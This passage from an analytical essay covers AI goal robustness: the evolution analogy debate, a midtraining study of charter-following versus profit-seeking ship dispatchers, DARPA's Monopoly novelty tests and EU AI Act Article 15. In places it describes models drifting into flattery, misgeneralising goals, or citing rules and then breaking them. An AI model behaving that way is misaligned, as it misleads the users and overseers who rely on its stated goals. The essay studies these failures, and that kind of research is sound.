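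On this view, we should expect evolved minds to pursue the particular things that selection favoured, such as food, sex and the care of children, rather than fitness itself. Most people still pursue those things. Sotala also disputes that contraception broke a simple link between sex and reproduction. Babies die without care, and people have long limited their families through neglect or infanticide, so a desire for sex was never enough to ensure surviving children. In a 2022 survey he cites, 22 per cent of people neither had nor wanted children, which leaves 78 per cent who had or wanted them. An AI that developers train consistently towards one goal might keep it better still. He regards human history, if anything, as weak evidence that alignment will last.

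Sotala is right that people did not abandon a goal they once had, since no ancestor pursued genetic fitness as such. But developers often value a trained behaviour only for the result it usually brings. Suppose a company rewards an assistant for answers that users rate highly, because useful answers tend to get high ratings. If users later start to prefer flattery, the assistant may keep the same goal but stop being useful. It would be caught in an evolutionary trap, like a mayfly laying eggs on asphalt. Human drives, similarly, no longer lead as reliably to genetic success. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, remarks that if people explicitly wanted genetic success, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors.

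### Lifetimes and training runs

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to the comparison. Genes set up a brain and its system of rewards, and the brain then learns throughout life, so a person who grows up today learns in a world that contains ice cream and contraceptives. Ancestral and modern people are therefore separate systems of the same design, trained on different experiences, rather than one trained system before and after a change of conditions. The equivalent in AI would be to train a fresh model on new data and find that it behaves differently from the old one, as expected.

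Pope also offers an explanation for the sudden growth of human abilities that doesn't imply AI will repeat it. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. In most animals, nearly all this learning disappears at death. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of it through culture, knowledge could grow about 100,000 times as fast as genetic information. AI developers have no similar store of lost learning to draw on, because they already use most of their computation to train one large model. Pope says that to repeat evolution's result, they would have to build a learner whose rewards ignore human aims, give it billions of times as much optimisation as the process that designed it, and then never intervene.

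The figures are rough, since an update in a brain and a generation of selection are different units. But the structural difference is real, so contraception can't be used as direct evidence about a finished model whose parameters no longer change. The general problem remains, since the CoinRun agents pursued the wrong goal after a single course of training. The human case is also still a warning for systems that keep learning in use, because rewards that produce the intended goals in one environment may produce different goals in another. Pope himself considers it riskier, though manageable, for AI systems to keep refining their own training data.

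### Whether people count as a success

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts the analogy but draws the opposite conclusion. He estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species on a measure such as the number of copies of their genes. He argues that if greater intelligence usually destroyed evolved goals, we might expect to find ruins left by other intelligent species that stopped reproducing, but nobody has found any. He thinks the details of human motivation don't matter when the overall result is so good.

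Critics answered that selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to total numbers. For example, a gene might give its carriers 5 per cent more surviving offspring than non-carriers, but reduce everyone's offspring by up to 10 per cent as it spreads. Carriers would always have more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene would take over. Each individual would then leave 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times as many offspring as before, and the population might shrink. A large population is therefore not a reliable sign of what selection favoured. Cannell responded that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure, but whether they count as one depends on which measure is used.

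| Measure | Human record |
|---|---|
| Number of people | Great success |
| Survival of the species | Success so far |
| Persistence of evolved drives | Mostly success |
| Genetic success of individuals, given their options | Mostly failure |

Human history is also a single case, and a biased one, because nobody would be here to discuss it if intelligence had driven our ancestors to extinction. Cannell acknowledges this and relies on the absence of ruins left by other species, but that could equally mean that no other species got far enough to leave any. The change is also still under way. Most countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 births per woman that keep a population stable, and contraception is recent compared with the time selection needs to respond. Human history is good evidence that drives can stop producing their former results in new conditions, but we can't use it to estimate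 how often trained goals will fail or how badly.

### Conditions that a system creates

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and instead compares training to learning over a human lifetime. In his story, an imaginary designer called Ev stands for the AI programmer. About 100,000 years ago, she builds humans to spread their genes. She gives them brains that learn, adds drives such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to injury, and tests them in Africa, where they do well. She then leaves, and when she returns today, she finds people exploring imaginary landscapes in video games, drinking cola and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them.

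Most of Ev's surprises came from conditions that people created themselves, not from a new climate or predator. People created these conditions by producing ideas, keeping the ones that worked and building on them, which Byrnes calls a self-generated distribution shift. This method works in any subject where people can tell good ideas from bad ones, so abilities keep growing, but nothing comparable keeps the original goals in place.

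He also presents the case that alignment generalises further than abilities. People can often judge a result without knowing how to produce it. For example, someone who doesn't know how to engineer a plague can still firmly oppose one. An AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to actions beyond any human's ability, and ask people when it was unsure.

Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. If people take part in each round of discovery, they can say what they want as new options appear. If an AI goes through many rounds alone, its early goals may fit its later understanding badly. He considers three grounds for optimism:

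- People may stay involved at every step. Byrnes expects somebody to build systems that no longer need them. In January 2025, he thought that publicly available models could not yet make open-ended discoveries alone, a judgement that may already be out of date.
- A well-motivated AI may use its inventiveness only on the task it has been set, and not to find new ways of satisfying its own drives. Byrnes regards this as neither safe by default nor hopeless.
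- Developers can do better than Ev, who could not inspect a brain's workings and did not supervise anyone after she left. They might also give an AI the intended goal explicitly. But nobody has tested whether such a goal would survive unlimited rounds of new ideas.

He ends up mostly pessimistic. His account of the disagreement is persuasive because it explains why experience with closely supervised models is not enough to tell us what autonomous ones would do. But Ev's surprises all come from the same human history that Soares, Sotala and Cannell dispute, so the story clarifies the argument but does not add a second case.

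### Ships, rules and profits

Researchers can vary how a language model is trained and repeat the test. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a task in which a model reads about five ships and a trade route and chooses which ship to send. The model could choose the cheapest crew to maximise profit, or follow a charter of seven rules, which on average cost about one and a half times as much.

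The researchers first trained models on documents that described dispatchers with one of these motives. This stage, called midtraining, comes between a model's main training and its training to act as an assistant. They then gave each model 8,192 examples of the task in which following the charter and seeking profit meant choosing the same ship. Finally, they tested it on cases where the two conflicted. In other runs, they replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with cases that favoured the motive the documents had not described. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, after midtraining on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words).

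| Motive in the documents | Training examples | Choices that fit the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

The ambiguous runs are encouraging. Models that saw the same examples pursued different goals in new cases, depending on what they had read beforehand, so developers can influence goals in a way that natural selection cannot. But a little contrary evidence largely undid the effect. This is less strange than the 2 per cent figure makes it sound, because those 164 examples were the only ones that separated the two goals, and all of them pointed the same way, so a model that changed its behaviour was learning what the examples taught. It is worrying that a few mistaken examples could so easily do this by accident. The change would also be hard to notice in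 conversation, since the charter-trained models knew the charter and endorsed it about equally with or without the contrary examples.

The goals also extended only weakly to rules that the training examples did not cover. In another test, all the examples followed the charter but covered only five of its seven rules. Models learned those five almost perfectly with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in a model with 27 billion parameters. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two rules without giving examples.

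The method of later training also mattered. When another model was trained to imitate ambiguous examples, charter documents made it choose the charter 34 per cent more often than a comparison model. When it was trained by reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 per cent. When it did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the profitable ship anyway, so it had kept the knowledge without always acting on it.

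This is fairly strong evidence that a trained goal can be fragile while abilities remain intact, at least in a fictional shipping office. Baines and colleagues warn that their methods probably differ from those of leading AI companies. The fragility may also depend on the set-up, which is a reason to vary it more widely. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* did this with simpler agents, using more than 100 training procedures and running each agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It tested whether someone who knew the training could predict the behaviour. If people can learn to make such predictions for large models, they will have less need for analogies with apes.

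### Human values in unfamiliar conditions

The computer scientist Wei Dai argues that copying human values, or deferring to human judgement, may not make an AI's goals robust, because human values may not be robust themselves. Machine-learning systems often fail on altered inputs and under distribution shifts, and he sees no reason to expect the processes behind human values to be immune. He once thought of human misjudgements as rare faults, but came to think that people may behave sensibly only within a small range of the situations they could face. If so, an AI that copied people faithfully would copy this weakness, and it might also take people outside that range by inventing new technologies or arguments.

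Other researchers replied that people can notice when a situation is strange and reason about it carefully, and that such reasoning has worked far from ancestral conditions. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other. But both can go wrong in the same direction, for instance when someone reasons towards a conclusion they already want. He suggested that cults and Nazism exploited such weaknesses. These examples make his worry plausible but don't show how large the problem is, and nobody can search for arguments that corrupt human values as thoroughly as a program can search for images that fool a network.

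A milder case is the liking for sweet food, which was useful when sugar was scarce and now helps to sell soft drinks. Byrnes thinks technology tends to find more direct ways of satisfying old drives. He also thinks most people's deepest values have been protected so far because they depend on interactions with other people, which machines could not imitate well. Convincing artificial companions might change that. An AI with human-like social drives could be vulnerable in the same way.

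Byrnes nevertheless considers giving AI systems such drives and accepting whatever they come to value after learning and reflection, much as each generation hands the future to the next. This would avoid having to fix a goal permanently, but Dai's objection applies fully. Obedience has a related problem. Byrnes points out that governments fund research on dangerous viruses even though, in his view, the risk of a leak far outweighs the benefits. An AI that obeyed those governments would help with the research. To refuse, it would need some source of good judgement other than their preferences.

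## Whether robustness can be required and tested

Even if nobody can be sure that an AI system will keep its abilities and goals in new conditions, people could refuse to use one that isn't robust, but they would need to decide what to require and how to check it. Some researchers would make robustness part of the definition of AGI. Lehman and colleagues call it a pillar of general intelligence and ask whether anyone can claim to be approaching AGI without it.

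### Definitions of general intelligence

Many definitions of AGI are based on how many tasks a system can do. Meredith Morris and her colleagues define it as performing a wide range of tasks at or above human level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel with five levels of generality, the highest of which covers all human cognitive tasks in every domain. These definitions are easy to apply to any one task, but as *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out, nobody can complete the list. A system could do everything on the list, fail at the first surprise and still count as AGI. This is less likely if the list includes work that regularly involves surprises, such as emergency medicine and repair engineering, or the ability to learn new skills, which Morris and her colleagues do include.

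Other definitions focus on how a system learns. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. If two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after a billion, the first is more intelligent on this definition. Chollet controls for experience because enough of it can produce high skill with hardly any generalisation.

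Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that an intelligent system in this sense has limited memory and time, must respond in real time, and faces tasks that nobody specified before it was built. By this definition, a program that cannot adapt is not intelligent, however well it performs.

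Neither definition guarantees robustness. A system might learn efficiently but still need ten attempts at a task where the first mistake is fatal. Adaptation in Wang's sense means using past experience to predict the future, and the prediction can be wrong. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests that success at tasks should count for slightly more. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* also raises the practical difficulty that a system with sufficiently broad training may only appear to learn.

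Wang argues that no definition of intelligence is acceptable if it excludes an average human being. People sometimes fail in unforeseen conditions, as Burke and Wills did at Cooper Creek, so by this test a machine that occasionally does so can still be generally intelligent. A machine that failed in nearly every new situation that people manage would have a weak claim to general intelligence under Chollet's or Wang's definition, but might still qualify under a definition based on a list of tasks.

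It makes more sense to base a robustness requirement on what a system is used for than on whether it is labelled AGI. A car's braking system needs to be robust even though it has no general intelligence, while an AGI used only to suggest crossword clues could fail without harming anyone.

### What a requirement could ask for

One option is to require a minimum score in new conditions the testers keep secret. A pass would show that the system can handle some changes its developers did not specifically prepare it for, but only changes the testers could think of. Xu (2024), in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, argues that partly open test worlds may measure skill at particular problems, and that only a fully open world can properly test intelligence. Secrecy also becomes less effective once developers know what kind of changes to expect, because they can train for them, as may have happened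 with ARC-AGI-3.

A requirement could instead allow a system to fail, as long as it fails safely. The system would have to detect unfamiliar conditions, then stop or ask for help. This takes less ability than coping with those conditions, but false alarms can make it impractical. Suppose that one situation in 10,000 is new, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of these but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary situations. In a million situations, it would stop the system correctly 90 times and wrongly 9,999 times. Staff who answered the calls would soon expect every alarm to be false. Stopping must also be safe, which it was not for the Waymo cars that stopped in the middle of intersections. Passing the test would therefore show that the detector and the fallback work together in the conditions tested, including when many machines ask for help at once.

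The third possibility is a record of survival. Lehman and colleagues mention the Lindy effect, the idea that an adaptable solution that has lasted a long time is more likely to keep lasting than an untested one. Their example is the coelacanth, a fish that has persisted for 400 million years. The advantage of a record over any test is that it includes surprises no tester would have invented. But it proves only that the system survived what happened, perhaps by luck. If a system runs for 20 years without a disaster, and every year carries the same independent risk, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk is below about 14 per cent a year. Few AI models stay in use for nearly that long, and each new version has to start its own record.

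A record could also show whether a system improves after shocks. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* that a fully developed system should be "antifragile", getting better at handling adverse events as an immune system does. This would complicate regulation, because a system that changes in use is no longer exactly the system that passed the test.

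### DARPA's novelty tests

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme called SAIL-ON to test systematically how AI systems respond to novelty. It began in November 2019, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020), and is now complete. DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty* (2019), defines novelty as a situation that violates stated or unstated assumptions about agents, their environment or their interactions. DARPA objected that researchers who studied novelty usually invented it themselves and knew what their systems would face, so it had some teams create new conditions and others build systems to handle them.

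The systems had to detect that something had changed, characterise the change, and adapt to it. The teams sorted changes into eight levels, which *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) lists as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events.

One test used the board game Monopoly, in which players buy properties and charge one another rent. A player must own every property of one colour before building houses on any of them. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) gives the example of Boardwalk, the most expensive property, changing from blue to lime green. It then forms a colour group by itself, so its owner can build there at once. A player who understands the rules should take advantage of this. If the only other blue property also turned lime green, the change would make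 almost no difference.

Each program played a long series of games against three simpler programs. The first games followed the normal rules. Then the evaluators introduced one change without warning and kept it in place for the remaining games. The program had to signal when it was confident that something had changed, and it could not go offline to retrain. The evaluators compared the share of games it won before and after the change, and looked at the last games separately because adapting might take time. They had a library of about 45 to 50 changes. Some were obvious, such as a third die, while others could be detected only statistically, such as a biased die.

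*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent evaluation of the program it describes, which won 76 per cent of its games under the normal rules. The program looked only one move ahead and judged positions with a formula based on the current rents, dice and so on, which it could update when any of these changed. The table shows how often it detected each kind of change and how many games it won afterwards.

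| Kind of change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes of object or action | detected 40%, won 71% | detected 47%, won 65% | detected 48%, won 29% |
| Changed attributes, such as rents | detected 90%, won 70% | detected 90%, won 94% | detected 75%, won 62% |
| Changed layout or colour groups | detected 52%, won 75% | detected 32%, won 78% | detected 32%, won 82% |

Detecting changes had little connection with performing well. The program missed two-thirds of the hard layout changes but still won more often with them than under the normal rules. It detected almost half of the hard new classes but performed terribly with them. Another team's program, in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021), detected 73.8 per cent of the changes without a false alarm, and the changes it missed did not always reduce its win rate. A requirement for safe failure would need to count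 only the missed changes that do harm.

Later results were better. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) describes a program that independent evaluators tested with more than 60 changes. The program detected all of them except a fifth of one hard group, which it missed because it never took the action that would have revealed them. One of them took effect only when a player owned all the green properties, which are expensive to collect. A robot might likewise have to try something risky to discover that its surroundings had changed.

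The program detected changes by comparing its predictions with the results. If a player with $500 paid to leave jail, the program predicted that $450 would remain, since the usual fine was $50. If $477 remained instead, it tried every fine from $1 to $500 and inferred that the fine was now $23. In the team's own tests, programs with this ability won 7 to 17 percentage points more games than programs without it. But the search worked because programmers had already made the fine a number that could change, so the team had anticipated this type of change, though not the particular one.

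Kejriwal and Thomas also say that some good faith is always necessary in these tests, because a program might detect a change from clues in the software instead of from the game. A company whose product needed to pass might be less scrupulous than a university team.

### Fixed strategies under changed rules

*Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* tested players that could not adapt. One of the study's two games was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Thirty strategies played 100 rounds against one another with these payoffs and with 20 altered sets of payoffs. The researchers adjusted the scores so that the two players' results always added up to 1.

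Multiplying every payoff by 100 made no difference, as expected, but other changes reversed which strategies did well. The scores of players that always cooperated or always defected ranged from about 0.35 to 0.65. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move, had much steadier scores. For 27 of the 30 strategies, the shift from the original score was statistically significant at the 99 per cent level.

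Tit-for-tat's steadiness comes partly from the scoring. Because it copies its opponent, the number of times each player defects can differ by at most one. Their totals are therefore usually similar whatever the payoffs are, and the adjusted score stays near one-half even if both do badly. A steady score shows that tit-for-tat seldom falls far behind, not that it handles new rules well.

In the other game, two-player poker, ten strategies faced five changes, such as swapping the players' hands before they showed them. The strategy that chose actions at random had the highest average robustness. But it had also done well under the normal rules, when one of the more elaborate ones kept only 24 per cent of the money against it. The paper defines robustness as the average score after a change, so strong players can seem robust even if their scores fall a lot. A requirement would have to specify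 whether it limits the drop in performance or sets a minimum, because a system that falls from 99 to 95 per cent may be preferable to one that stays at 80.

Testers can also misjudge which behaviour a change to a test rewards. In one altered version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator gets 15,200 points and a lone defector 1,110, while both get 6 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. The paper calls cooperation the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does, but it is the best choice only against a defector. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 1,110 points instead of 6. The more cooperative strategies did score higher in the experiment, but a regulator who graded systems on whether they cooperated would sometimes penalise the best choice.

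### What a clean test record proves

A system that fails with probability *p* on each trial has a (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. For *p* = 1 per cent, that chance is about 4.9 per cent, so if a system passes all 300, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. In general, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure.

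This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions the system will meet in use. Unforeseen conditions, by definition, are not in the sample. If they make up a share *q* of real situations, the overall failure rate is

(1 − *q*) × (failure rate in familiar conditions) + *q* × (failure rate in unforeseen conditions)

The 300 trials put an upper limit on only the first of these failure rates, and the other could be as high as 100 per cent. The overall limit therefore depends on *q*, which no number of ordinary trials can measure. If *q* is 1 per cent, the overall limit is about 2 per cent instead of 1, and if *q* is 10 per cent, it is about 11 per cent.

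Withheld novel conditions help only if there are many different ones. The 2023 Monopoly evaluation ran at least 600 series of games but used only a little over 60 different changes to the game. Repeating a change reduces the effect of lucky dice but doesn't test the program on a new one. Even if the program had handled 60 changes perfectly, the upper limit on its failure rate for new changes would have been about 5 per cent, and that limit would have applied only to the sort of changes the evaluators invented.

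### Many designs or many copies

Having many machines in use may not solve the problem of small samples, because machines that all run the same program share its weaknesses. A thousand cars can still cover many miles, and they will meet some conditions that no tester imagined.

Suppose each design has a 10 per cent chance of failing when a particular new condition arises. If 1,000 machines have 1,000 different designs that fail independently, about 100 will fail, and the number will nearly always be between 70 and 130. If they are 1,000 copies of one design, there is a 90 per cent chance that none fails and a 10 per cent chance that all do. The average loss is 100 machines in both cases, and someone who relies on a single machine faces the same 10 per cent risk. But only the identical machines have a real chance of all failing at once, which is why bet-hedging benefits lineages whose members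 all face the same weather.

A few designs would provide much of this protection. With ten independent designs and 100 copies of each, the chance of losing every machine falls from one in ten to one in ten billion, and the chance of losing at least half is about one in 600. But the chance that at least one design fails rises to 65 per cent, so small disasters become more common as large ones become rarer. This is worthwhile for power grids or delivery fleets, where the surviving machines can cover for the rest. If a single failure is intolerable, for instance because any one system could help somebody release a deadly virus, using more designs makes things worse, since each one adds another chance of failure.

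Diversity would also be expensive. Somebody would have to develop, maintain and secure each design, and most users would get something other than the best one available. Testing would be harder too, because 300 trials divided among ten designs leave only 30 for each. Even if a design passed all 30, its failure rate could probably be shown only to be below about 10 per cent. Companies would have little reason to pay for diversity voluntarily, since each benefits from selling more copies of its best product while the public bears much of the harm from a general failure.

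A regulator that required diversity would need to measure whether designs fail together, since companies that use similar training data and methods may produce systems with the same weaknesses. Even a different type of neural network gave a Go program little protection against newly trained attackers. If one new condition in 20 defeats every design of the current kind, having 1,000 such designs does not reduce the 5 per cent chance that a new condition will defeat them all. A simpler fallback that works on different principles might be a cheaper precaution, though it would have to be good enough to take over.

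### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lives. These systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education, and some safety components of products. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers may meet this requirement with technical redundancy, such as backups and fail-safe plans. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later training.

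Article 15 sets no maximum failure rate and does not require tests with withheld novel conditions. The Act's risk management rules cover only known and reasonably foreseeable risks, which leaves out most of what Lehman and colleagues worry about. Other provisions come closer to the remaining two kinds of requirement. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to stop it in a safe state, and the developer must monitor its performance after release. Article 15 does not require diversity, and a backup that is just a copy would probably fail in the same unforeseen conditions as the original.

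The duty in Article 15 depends on how a system is used, so it would not apply to an AGI just for being an AGI. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, which include adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents.

Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

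Slow work on technical standards was one reason for the delay. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted measures to speed up the work, aiming to finish the standards by the end of 2026. A system that meets an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. In practice, the robustness standard will therefore largely determine what "as resilient as possible" means and whether developers have to test for anything they did not foresee.
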